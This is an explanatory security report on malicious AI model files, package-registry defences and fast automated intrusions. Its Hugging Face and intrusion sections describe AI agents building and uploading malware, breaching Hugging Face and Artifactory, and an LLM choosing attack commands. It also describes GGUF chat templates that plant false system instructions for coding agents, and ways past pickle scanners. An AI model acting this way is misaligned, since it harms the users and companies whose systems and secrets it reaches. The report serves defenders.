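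Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Older models use pickle more. According to *PickleBall* (2025), 21% of models existed only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. These download counts probably overstate how many pickle files people load, since many repositories keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors one.

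### Scripts shipped beside the model

Safetensors files also leave out the code that defines how a model computes with its weights. The user's software already includes this code for well-known designs, but the publisher of a new design puts it in the repository as Python scripts. The user has to allow these scripts to run, usually with a setting called trust_remote_code. Loading the model then runs a stranger's code, even if the weights are in a safe format. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms.

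An attacker doesn't need to include a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of an account that published a fake Llama model on November 24, 2026. JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and sent its own API key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face.

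That model carried its malicious code in pickle files as well as in scripts. Five hours later the same account published another model, which contained scripts but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

The trust_remote_code setting can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. In one, the library checked a repository's configuration for custom code and then fetched the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get a script past the check. The chance of hitting any one user is tiny, but an attacker with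 a popular repository could keep making and undoing the change until it coincided with someone's download. Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws on May 1, 2026.

### A model that asks the user to run the malware

Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, another format that stores data rather than Python instructions. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Commonly used software runs the template in a restricted environment where it can't reach the operating system, but the template can still add text to the model's input that the user never sees.

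Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. One attacker, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, had uploaded two models with a remote-control program hidden at the end of the file, in a part that the loading software does not read. The models' chat templates were harmless at first, but on the day of the scan the attacker changed them so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked the hidden program from the model file and started it.

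The other attacker targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of the downloads may also predate the template changes, and a user still had to run the command.

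### How scanners check a pickle file

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and list the functions the file would import. They check these against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both.

A list of forbidden functions can't be complete, because a pickle file can call almost anything installed on the machine. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) mentions more than a hundred PyPI packages with functions that can run code. Each function has to be listed separately, and any new package can add another. A list of permitted functions avoids this problem but rejects many harmless models. Even a permitted function can be dangerous, depending on what the file does with it.

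The scanner also has to read the file exactly as the loading software will. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, the most widely used of these scanners and one that Hugging Face runs. PickleScan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch, the library that loads most pickle models, looked at the contents. A pickle file with the wrong extension made the scan fail but loaded normally. A damaged checksum in a compressed model had the same effect. The third flaw was that PickleScan looked for exact module names, so a file that used a part of a forbidden module got a milder label, as GCVE explains. JFrog reported the flaws on June 29, 2025, and PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed them on September 2.

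Two of the three flaws made the scan fail without finding anything. JFrog advises companies to reject any model whose scan fails, which would have blocked files exploiting those two flaws even before the fix. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the advice is sound whichever scanner a company uses.

Qin and colleagues compared scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO follows a file's instructions without running the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge what the file does with each suspicious function.

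| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that a scanner managed to scan, which makes the older tools look better than they are. All three tools failed to scan the same seven malicious files, so PickleScan's perfect score excludes at least those seven. ModelScan's figures imply that it judged seven malicious files safe and couldn't scan nine more, so it failed to catch about one in six.

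Even DITTO's false-positive rate would be a burden across a whole hub. If, hypothetically, a hub scanned 100,000 pickle files and ten were malicious, DITTO would catch all ten but also flag about 700 harmless files, while PickleScan would flag about 28,700. DITTO is also slower, at about four seconds a file, and its results depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly demonstrations that did no real damage.

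DITTO doesn't examine functions on PyTorch's list of permitted functions, because Qin and colleagues know of no attack that uses only those. However, three months earlier Pradhan and colleagues had described an attack that replaces a permitted function with the attacker's own code. It got past Hugging Face's scanners and PyTorch's restricted loading mode. The attack appears to need an altered library on the victim's machine. Qin and colleagues assume that the machine is clean, but that assumption fails if the victim has just installed a malicious PyPI package.

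### How common malicious models are

| Scan | Models scanned | Malicious models found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | about 760,000 | 91 | about 120 |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 | about 1,100 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 | 5 | about 1.5 |

These rates differ by a factor of more than 700 because each scan looked for something different, so no single rate describes the whole hub. ModelTracer loaded the models and recorded what they did, while Düzgün's search found hidden instructions and programs in GGUF files. The first two figures come from Pradhan and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Hugging Face has presumably removed many malicious models since those scans.

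Few popular models seem to be malicious. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe", but the team inspected them by hand and found them all harmless. The team also found nothing malicious in another 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result. The "unsafe" label may be more accurate for obscure models, which the sample excluded.

Another 2,998 of the 8,859 files with a result, about a third, had the milder label "caution". If that many popular files carry a warning, most users will learn to ignore it.

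### What hubs and package registries check at upload

Hugging Face runs scanners from several companies on uploaded files, including PickleScan and the antivirus service VirusTotal, and shows users the results. HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face had also sent VirusTotal the files that OpenAI's agents uploaded in July. PyPI does less checking, and Pradhan and colleagues criticise it for having no automated security review. It relies heavily on outside researchers instead, like the one who reported mlflow-ui.

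Every package contains code, so a registry can't treat the presence of code as suspicious and has to work out what the code does. A model hub has an easier job with weights, which don't need code. It could refuse pickle files for new models, and people could still share their weights in other formats. Hugging Face warns about pickle files instead of refusing them. The scripts in a model repository are as hard to judge as a package, and the hub's pickle scanners don't cover them.

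Model hubs protect users less than registries do against changes made after publication. On npm and PyPI, a publisher can't change the contents of a released version and has to publish a new one. A model repository keeps its name when its files change, and software that requests a model by name normally gets the latest files. This let Mir2k change the templates without publishing a new model.

### What the defences cost users

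| Defence | Fake Privacy Filter | Malicious pickle | Malicious scripts | Mir2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe formats only | No help | Stops it | No help | No help |
| Loading in isolation | Limits the damage if the user runs the script there | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Helps unless the user runs the command elsewhere |
| Verified publishers only | Stops it | Stops most | Stops most | Stops it |
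| Pinning an exact version | No help | Stops later changes | Stops later changes | Stops the template change |

Safe formats are the easiest protection when a publisher offers one, because the user only has to choose a different file. People who need a model that exists only as pickle don't have that option. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only listed functions. This stopped the pickle files in the AI agent's fake Llama model, but such restrictions also reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, a similar loader, refused 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 in the YOLO family of image-recognition models. A user whose model is refused may turn the restriction off, which would also let a malicious file run.

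Loading a model in isolation means using a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no open internet connection. It works whatever format the attacker chose, but it takes time to set up and can be awkward if the model needs a graphics card or large amounts of private data. To avoid isolating every load, users can open a pickle file in isolation once, save the weights as safetensors and use only that copy afterwards. This works only if their software already has the code for the model's design.

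An isolated machine still needs a source of models, but allowing all traffic to Hugging Face also lets malware send stolen data there, as the AI agent's malware did. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the hub but not upload to it.

Hubs can mark accounts whose owners they have verified, and a company can restrict its staff to downloads from those accounts. This restriction would have blocked the fake Privacy Filter, though individual users would have had to notice that the mark was missing. It would also exclude a lot of useful work by individuals, such as GGUF versions of large companies' models. Five of the six related repositories HiddenLayer found were disguised as GGUF files, probably because people are used to getting those from strangers. Verification also doesn't show whether somebody has stolen the publisher's token.

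Pinning a model to a commit hash keeps out later changes, as it did for most pipelines that had pinned Trivy's Actions. Someone who had pinned a Mir2k model before November 26 would have kept the harmless template, though the file would still have contained the hidden program. Pinning should also have defeated the diffusers attack that relied on quickly changing files between two requests, because both requests would have returned the same files. But users who pin have to check and adopt each update by hand, including security fixes. Pinning wouldn't have helped against the fake Privacy Filter, whose script fetched its commands from another site. A one-day cooldown on new repositories would have helped, though users would have to wait a day for every new model. The cooldown would already have expired for the six related repositories, which were 13 days old when HiddenLayer published its report.

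## What npm and PyPI changed, and the bee-js release that passed the checks

When the first Shai-Hulud worm reached npm in September 2025, an attacker who stole the right token could publish a malicious package without anyone confirming it. npm has since tightened nearly every step between stealing a token and infecting a victim's machine. Even so, on November 9, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of bee-js, a JavaScript library for the Swarm storage network, and npm offered it as the newest version for about 75 minutes.

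PyPI made its main changes before the worms appeared. It introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and began requiring two-factor authentication in January 2024 (Robert, 2026). It also freezes releases after 14 days, which should stop an attacker from adding a malicious file to a version people already trust. Its quarantine, which caught mlflow-ui, blocks installation of suspicious projects while administrators examine them. These measures did not keep attackers out of LiteLLM in March, because the attackers had an upload token, which needs no second factor, and the project had not yet moved to trusted publishing.

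| Change | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | PyPI April 2023, npm July 2025 | Optional |
| 90-day limit on npm tokens that can publish | October and November 2025 | In force |
| End of npm's "classic" tokens | December 9, 2025 | Complete |
| Minimum package age in npm's installer | February 2026 | Off by default |
| Staged publishing on npm (a person approves each release) | May 22, 2026 | Optional |
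| npm 12 blocks install scripts | July 8, 2026 | On by default |
| Three-day wait in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | July 2026 | On by default |
| Limits on npm tokens that skip two-factor confirmation | July 31, 2026 | Can still publish until about January 2027 |
| GitHub Package Firewall | October 2026 | Public preview |

### The end of long-lived npm tokens

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed allowing only three ways to publish: by hand with a second factor, with a token valid for seven days, or through trusted publishing. Under the milder rules that followed, described in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), a new publishing token expires after seven days by default, but its owner can choose up to 90 days. Previously there was no upper limit.

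Shorter token lifetimes help against thieves who use a token long after stealing it, as the Gheist attacker apparently did with GitHub tokens, but they do little against a worm that publishes within minutes of finding one.

GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set November 19 as the last day for classic tokens, an older type that gave broad access to an account. GitHub revoked them only on December 9, according to *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). The second Shai-Hulud wave began during the delay, on November 24. It is unclear how many of the tokens it used were classic ones, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

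Since that December, a developer who logs in to npm from their own computer gets a two-hour session and needs a second factor to publish during it. By default, new packages also require a second factor for publishing, but existing packages, including all the popular ones that attackers most want, kept their old settings.

On May 19, 2026, after the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks, npm cancelled every token that could publish without a second factor. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that some automated releases then failed until maintainers repaired them. Owners could create new tokens of this kind, but GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) reports that on July 31, as planned, GitHub stopped them from being used to manage accounts and maintainers or edit trusted-publishing settings.

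GitHub (2026) also describes a safeguard against account theft. After an email address change or the use of a recovery code, npm makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) collects reactions from Hacker News, including one from a commenter who had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let the buyer ship code to roughly 70,000 companies, and an author who no longer reads that mailbox would probably not notice within 72 hours.

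### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing removes the stored token that the worms and TeamPCP were looking for. The maintainer tells npm which workflow file in which GitHub repository may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed statement of its identity. The job sends the statement to npm, which checks it against the maintainer's setting and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

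Until October 2026, npm made that comparison by name alone. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, but npm ignored it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could often create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security tested the attack on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 others that were exposed, which together had over a million downloads a month.

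Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced its fix on October 2. A package's first successful release now ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity, and an unused setting expires after 48 hours. It is unclear whether GitHub also repaired settings already used to publish a release, so maintainers who have renamed a repository should check their settings.

Trusted publishing also works only with a few large pipeline services. npm added CircleCI in April 2026, but Robert notes that maintainers who publish from elsewhere still have to use tokens. InfoQ describes adoption as uneven, and the May token reset supports this, since it broke releases at projects that still relied on stored tokens ten months after npm introduced trusted publishing.

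### What an attestation records

With trusted publishing, npm automatically adds a provenance attestation identifying the source repository, workflow and commit. A copy goes into a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Users can check that the signature is valid and that the package matches the attestation.

Checking for attestations catches an attacker who has a maintainer's password but publishes from somewhere else. In March 2026, attackers tricked the lead maintainer of Axios, a library for sending web requests, and published malicious versions by hand. StepSecurity (2026) calls the missing attestation the telltale sign of that attack.

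An attacker who can change the source code gets a valid attestation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes a September 9 attack on dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI assistants to other software. The attacker could already change the project's main branch, probably because malware had infected a developer's computer. They edited the release workflow so that any change to that branch started it, then edited it again 14 minutes later so that it could publish without human involvement. The resulting release was the package's newest version for almost 36 minutes, and its attestation correctly named the attacker's change to the code.

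CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that provenance shows "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". A user who looked up the change named in the attestation might have become suspicious, but few people read the source of every update.

The same thing happened in July at AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that one of the project's workflows ran code from a stranger's proposed change, which exposed a bot's token. The attacker used the token to change branches that publish automatically. This kind of attack had also worked against Trivy. GitHub had changed a default in June to block it, so the change either had not reached AsyncAPI's workflow or did not cover it.

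The JavaScript development newsletter Adventures in Nodeland notes that trusted publishing checks who published a package, but not whether that person meant to publish it.

### Asking a person before the release

npm added staged publishing to address that gap. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The maintainer can also restrict the trusted-publishing setting so that the pipeline can add packages to the queue but not publish them. With that restriction, an attacker who controls the whole pipeline still needs the maintainer's phone or security key to publish.

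LiteLLM had a similar-looking rule in October that required two engineers for a release, but the attacker satisfied it with two stolen tokens. A second factor that stays on the maintainer's own device is harder to steal. The maintainer may still approve a poisoned release without looking at it, especially if it appears when a release is due.

Staged publishing requires a manual step for every release. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* explains why the maintainers of nuqs, a JavaScript library with over three million weekly downloads, accepted the extra work. They had wanted to rebuild their release process for some time, and the TanStack attack prompted them to start.

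### What npm 12 blocks

npm 12 skips unapproved install scripts and the automatic compilation of packages that include code for the machine's processor. It also refuses dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository or a web address. The compilation step matters because attackers had already begun hiding commands in the file that controls it, which got past scanners that looked only at install scripts (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

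Skipping an unapproved script does not make the installation fail, and the user sees at most a warning. A package that needed compiling may then break when an application tries to load it. Teams that want to catch this during installation can make skipped scripts an error.

Several popular packages can't work without their scripts, including the image processor sharp and the browser-testing tools Playwright and Cypress, so many projects will approve them. Gooding notes that the new default stops compromised versions of packages that a project has not already approved. Approved packages remain exposed, so attackers now have more reason to target them. npm's approval tool lists the command each script runs, but not what the script does once it starts.

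The new default also protects only people who have npm 12. npm comes bundled with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In July the npm team hoped to bring version 12 to the two Node.js releases with long-term support, but the Node.js team had to make that decision. If it decided against the change, many users would keep the old behaviour until they updated npm themselves.

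### bee-js 13.3.0

The poisoned bee-js was the newest version from 00:09 to 01:25 UTC on November 9. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that an install script fetched code to steal the user's wallet key and the password that unlocks it, and to leave a backdoor on the computer. Ethersphere, the project behind bee-js, also makes Swarm Desktop, an application for running a storage node at home. The attackers released a poisoned version of it at about 00:36.

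They published both through Ethersphere's own release automation, so the release looked to npm like any other from the project. An attestation for it could accurately name Ethersphere's repository and workflow, because the package did come from there, but it could not show that a thief had started the process. A user who required valid provenance would have had no reason to refuse the release.

How the attacker got in is less clear. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) attributes the releases to compromised maintainer accounts, while an Ethersphere maintainer blamed stolen pipeline credentials. Staged publishing would have stopped an attacker who had only the pipeline's credentials. An attacker with a maintainer's account would also have needed the second factor, but malware on the maintainer's computer might have been able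 to wait until the maintainer entered it.

The table compares bee-js with five other malicious npm releases from 2026. The last two columns assume that users checked provenance or had npm 12 with no prior approval for the package.

| Release | Came from the project's own pipeline | When the malware ran | Provenance check | npm 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node-ipc, May | No | When an application loaded it | Might reveal it | No help |
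| jscrambler, July | No | During installation | Might reveal it | Blocks it |
| AsyncAPI, July | Yes | When an application loaded it | No help | No help |
| keyv, August | Yes | During installation | No help | Blocks it |
| dforge-mcp, September | Yes | When the user started it | No help | No help |
| bee-js, November | Yes | During installation | No help | Blocks it |

For the first two, a provenance check helps only if the project's earlier versions had attestations or if someone compares the package with the public source. StepSecurity and SafeDep made that comparison for jscrambler, a tool that disguises JavaScript code, and found no matching change in its repository. AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp would have passed both checks. Only a person's approval before release, or a delay before installation, had a good chance of keeping them out.

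Socket roughly estimates that the poisoned bee-js had ten downloads, including those by scanners and mirrors. The number is low because bee-js is a small project. At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.1 million downloads in 76 minutes.

Swarm Desktop did worse, although npm's release checks don't apply to it. Its poisoned version stayed on GitHub for about eight and a half hours, and the built-in updater could offer it to Windows computers and newer Macs within ten minutes. The download count reached 65, again including downloads by researchers. The maintainers signed the clean replacement with a newly issued certificate, which suggests they no longer trusted the old one.

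### How a cooldown works

A cooldown starts when the registry receives a version. With a one-day cooldown, a machine that requested bee-js during the attack would have received the previous version, 13.2.0. The cooldown would have blocked 13.3.0 until 00:09 on November 10, almost 23 hours after npm removed it.

| Malicious release | How long it was available | One-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| dforge-mcp | 36 minutes | Keeps it out |
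| bee-js | 76 minutes | Keeps it out |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool | 93 minutes | Keeps it out |
| keyv | about 100 minutes | Keeps it out |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Keeps it out |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes, or up to 6 hours 22 minutes | Keeps it out |
| Packages hidden behind an editor task, May | possibly weeks | May fail |

The figures for npm packages measure how long the bad version was the default, except for Bitwarden, where iTnews' *Checkmarx-style supply chain attack hits password manager Bitwarden* (2026) gives the whole exposure. A seven-hour wait would have blocked even the longest of the six short cases. A one-day wait therefore leaves a margin of almost four times, and a three-day wait would have added no protection in these cases.

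The last row is a different kind of attack. JFrog's *Hijacked npm Packages Use Novel VSCode Autorun and Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) describes versions uploaded on May 25 and examined about a month later. npm has removed them, but it is unclear when. If they were still available on May 26, a machine with a one-day cooldown could have installed them. The list probably also overstates how well cooldowns work, because it can't include attacks that nobody has found yet.

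Robert reports that pnpm, a popular alternative to npm's own installer, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm has had an equivalent since February that is off unless the user turns it on. These defaults matter more as AI agents do more of the installing. Bloom estimates from monitoring several dozen organisations that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, and usually nobody reviews them.

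### If everybody waits, who finds the malware?

Most of the recent discoveries did not depend on a victim, so a universal cooldown would do more than delay the harm by a day. Socket flagged the poisoned jscrambler release six minutes after publication, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026). StepSecurity's scanner began flagging ChainDrop packages within five minutes of the keyv release, and researchers caught Tensorlake's in about 11 minutes. Kurmi (2026) credits StepSecurity's automated package analysis with detecting the TanStack attack. These companies fetch new versions immediately because that is their business, and they would keep doing so if everyone else waited.

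LiteLLM's March release best supports the objection. It was discovered because the malware severely disrupted one user's computer. Scanners might have found it soon afterwards, but nobody can be sure.

Attackers can also write malware that hides its harmful behavior during scanning. The February worm delayed its deeper search on developers' machines for 48 to 96 hours, longer than a one-day cooldown. The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026) reports that one of the three poisoned node-ipc versions did nothing unless it ran in one particular project. Running such a package in a test environment reveals nothing, so a scanner has to detect something suspicious in the code itself. Socket and StepSecurity did so, partly because the attacker had heavily disguised the code.

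So a cooldown depends on someone else checking the release. Even fast detection currently comes too late for the first installers, but with a cooldown it protects everyone who waits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called it the lowest-tech solution imaginable from a company with GitHub's code analysis tools. Another replied that a cooldown never needs new detection rules when attackers change how they disguise their malware. In September, npm's own malware scan missed an unchanged copy of the May worm, which supports the second commenter.

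### Urgent security fixes

Waiting to install a new version is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Attackers broke into OpenInfra Europe three days after the Artifactory flaw became public, so a three-day wait with no exceptions would have left no time to patch.

Dependabot exempts security updates from its three-day cooldown, so a fix for a known flaw goes to the project immediately. The exemption has to depend on a published security advisory. If a tool accepted the publisher's word that a release was urgent, an attacker would make the same claim. The exemption should also cover only the version that contains the fix, and the cooldown should still apply to any other packages that come with it.

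Some risk remains, because an attacker might poison the release that fixes a flaw. Installing the fix immediately is still the better choice for an internet-facing server when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A day's delay usually does little harm if the flaw is in a testing tool that only developers run.

### Where attackers are going instead

Intel 471 expects the new rules to make install scripts and stolen long-lived tokens less reliable for attackers, according to Expert Insights. The review, which ends in June 2026, already found attackers trying other methods.

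Some attackers moved the malicious command from the install script into the build step, which npm 12 has since blocked by default. Others put it in the package's ordinary code, as with node-ipc and AsyncAPI. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign that uploaded more than 700 such packages within 48 hours. The packages' instructions told developers to load the library, and loading it started the infection. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop these attacks, because developers have to run a package's code to use it.

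The packages JFrog examined contained a task for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, that ran when a developer opened the package's folder, if the developer had marked the folder as trusted. JFrog suspects the attackers chose this method so that their attack would still work under npm 12.

Attackers target the settings files of AI coding tools partly because the files often contain keys to AI services and other systems. The jscrambler malware searched for them in Claude Desktop, Cursor and several other programs. An attacker who can change these files can also connect the assistant to a malicious tool and have the assistant collect secrets. The February worm did this, and the Miasma toolkit, publicly released in June, includes a component for the same purpose. Registries have no control over these files because they are on the developer's computer.

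Attackers now target trusted publishing as well. Intel 471 describes a campaign called IronWorm that gained publishing rights through the link between GitHub and npm, without using a long-lived token. The firm therefore advises defenders to look for odd behaviour, such as a release with no matching source code, a sudden change to a build script or an unusual request for a publishing credential. Such checks would have caught the dforge-mcp attack, because the attacker changed the release workflow's trigger 14 minutes before it could publish.

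Attackers still use the old methods. The jscrambler attack used an install script three days after npm 12 came out, and bee-js used one four months later. Evidently enough machines still run older versions of npm for install scripts to work, or attackers believe so.

### What registry operators can afford

A registry can't have people review every release, so it has to choose between automatic checks and extra work for publishers. New rules also break things. In December 2025, GitHub temporarily restored an old way of logging in after its removal caused problems for users of older installers the month before. Before npm 12 came out, the npm team dropped a plan to reject unknown settings, which would have made upgrading harder. It kept the ban on unapproved install scripts, even though the ban breaks builds whose owners never checked what ran during installation.

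InfoQ notes that GitHub applies only the moderate protections automatically and leaves the strongest, trusted and staged publishing, optional. If staged publishing were mandatory, a person would have to be available for every release. That may be reasonable for packages with millions of users, and npm already singles out high-impact accounts for the 72-hour lock. It would be a lot to ask of a volunteer whose package has 50 users, for a tiny benefit.

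Several commenters in the InfoQ discussion want npm to let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. npm has declined for a decade, saying this would deter contributors. A signature made on the author's computer would have exposed an attacker who controlled only the pipeline. But if the pipeline holds the signing key, the attacker can sign releases too, and authors who publish frequent releases have good reason to put the key there. One commenter argues that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and because updates wait before they reach users.

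A cooldown is the easiest of these measures for a registry to adopt, because it needs only a publication date, which the registry already records. GitHub has built one into its Package Firewall, announced in October, which checks npm packages before they reach a laptop, a pipeline or a coding agent. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) reports that each company can choose how long the cooldown lasts. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub crea un firewall per bloccare i pacchetti malware prima dell'installazione* (2026), the preview is for customers of GitHub Enterprise Cloud, a paid service for companies. npm could give everyone else a cooldown by turning on the setting it already has, as pnpm did in April.

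## Protecting private repositories and networks against fast automated attackers

Cooldowns and quarantines keep bad packages off a company's machines, but they don't help once an attacker has a working credential. In several cases so far, the worst damage came after that point, inside the victims' own networks. An organisation decides how much each credential can do in its own network, which machines can reach the internet and how quickly someone responds to an alarm.

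### From an exposed notebook to a database

On May 10, 2026, an attacker used a known flaw to break into a marimo notebook, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes what followed. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | Began searching for credentials, and found two cloud keys |
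| 19:26:31 | Used a stolen cloud key for the first time |
| 19:26:52 | Requested a server login key from the company's secret store |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to the server that guards the internal network |
| 19:32:23 | Sent the last command to copy the internal database |

Clark writes that the attack took under an hour, but these times add up to 69 minutes. The attacker did nothing visible for 48 of them, so the active part lasted about 21 minutes. The last stretch, from the first use of a stolen cloud key to the database, took less than six minutes.

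Clark concludes that a language model was choosing the commands as it went. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", which there would be no reason to include in a prepared script. A person might type such a comment, but is unlikely to do so while opening eight sessions from six addresses in under two minutes. Clark also argues that a model guessed the names of the database tables, because the attacker copied them by name without knowing which application they belonged to. This argument is weaker, because the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one and may have taken the names from it.

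Clark doesn't identify the owner of these systems, and they may have been decoys for studying attackers, but the speed is still informative. Clark thinks the main change is that attacks take less human effort, because someone has to write the steps of a scripted attack for each kind of target, while an agent can read an unexpected result and decide what to try next.

### Many attempts and shared discoveries

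Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* contrasts a human attacker who tries five ways to get in with an agent that tries five hundred. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), five attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time, and five hundred about 99%. A company can therefore no longer safely ignore a weakness on the grounds that it would take an attacker too much work to find.

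This calculation assumes that every attempt has some chance of succeeding. If a credential doesn't permit an action, the five-hundredth request fails like the first. Some of the agents' requests at Hugging Face failed for this reason. Removing permissions and routes therefore works better against such attackers than making an attack tedious, as PyPI's sign-up process did for Mythos 5.

A discovery is more useful to an attack when agents share it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that agents sent about 70,000 messages and files through their message board. If a defender stops one agent but leaves its stolen credential valid, the others can still use it.

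All these attempts also produce warnings. Kaspersky notes that Hugging Face's systems blocked forged requests for several days without anyone reacting. Monitoring tools often classify blocked attempts as routine because the defence worked. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of these alerts when the number of blocked attempts jumps, since normal work rarely causes hundreds of failed logins across four systems in ten minutes.

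### Separate, short-lived and narrow credentials

If every program has its own login, investigators can tell from the logs which login an intruder is using and disable it without stopping the other programs. OpenAI's containers shared an Artifactory login, and Hugging Face's clusters shared a connector credential, which Akamai describes as "scoped to everything instead of to one thing".

Separate credentials help less if a company stores them all in one place, as Hugging Face did when it put 136 keys in one secret. They also fail if an intruder can use one credential to create new identities. The agents registered 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network with a single key, and according to Kaspersky, this didn't trigger an alert. A key for adding devices should work only once and expire soon.

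A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a credential. In the Sysdig case, the attacker first used a stolen cloud key 62 minutes after starting to search for credentials. A one-hour key issued before that search would have expired at least two minutes before the attacker used it, but only by luck, because another attacker might use a key within seconds. Short lifetimes work best against thieves who keep credentials for later, such as the Gheist attacker. They do little against malware running inside a program that keeps receiving new credentials, as at TanStack.

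They also don't help if the attacker steals the key that signs the credentials. Hatagale recommends storing signing keys in a device or cloud service that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures, but only until the company removed their access.

A credential with minimal rights can do only what its program needs. The marimo notebook's cloud keys gave access to a server login in the company's secret store, and notebooks rarely need such access. Without it, the attacker would have had to find another way to the database.

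Some rights allow much more than their names suggest. Hugging Face's storage driver could create pods anywhere in its cluster, and the agents used that right to take over a machine. Rights also accumulate when an administrator adds one to fix an urgent problem and nobody removes it afterwards. The rules therefore need regular checks, preferably by a program that tries forbidden actions and reports any that succeed.

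Turning off anonymous access to a repository is simple by comparison. It would have helped OpenAI on July 19, when agents found Artifactory's signing key in files that anyone could read without logging in. But attackers could exploit some of the flaws that JFrog fixed last summer without logging in, so a repository should also accept connections only from the machines that use it.

### A repository that can't fetch from anywhere

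A package repository usually has a list of the registries it may fetch from. At OpenAI, flaws in Artifactory let agents make it fetch from other addresses. A firewall outside the repository should therefore enforce the list too. With one in place, the agents could still have tricked Artifactory into sending requests, but those requests would have reached only the permitted registries.

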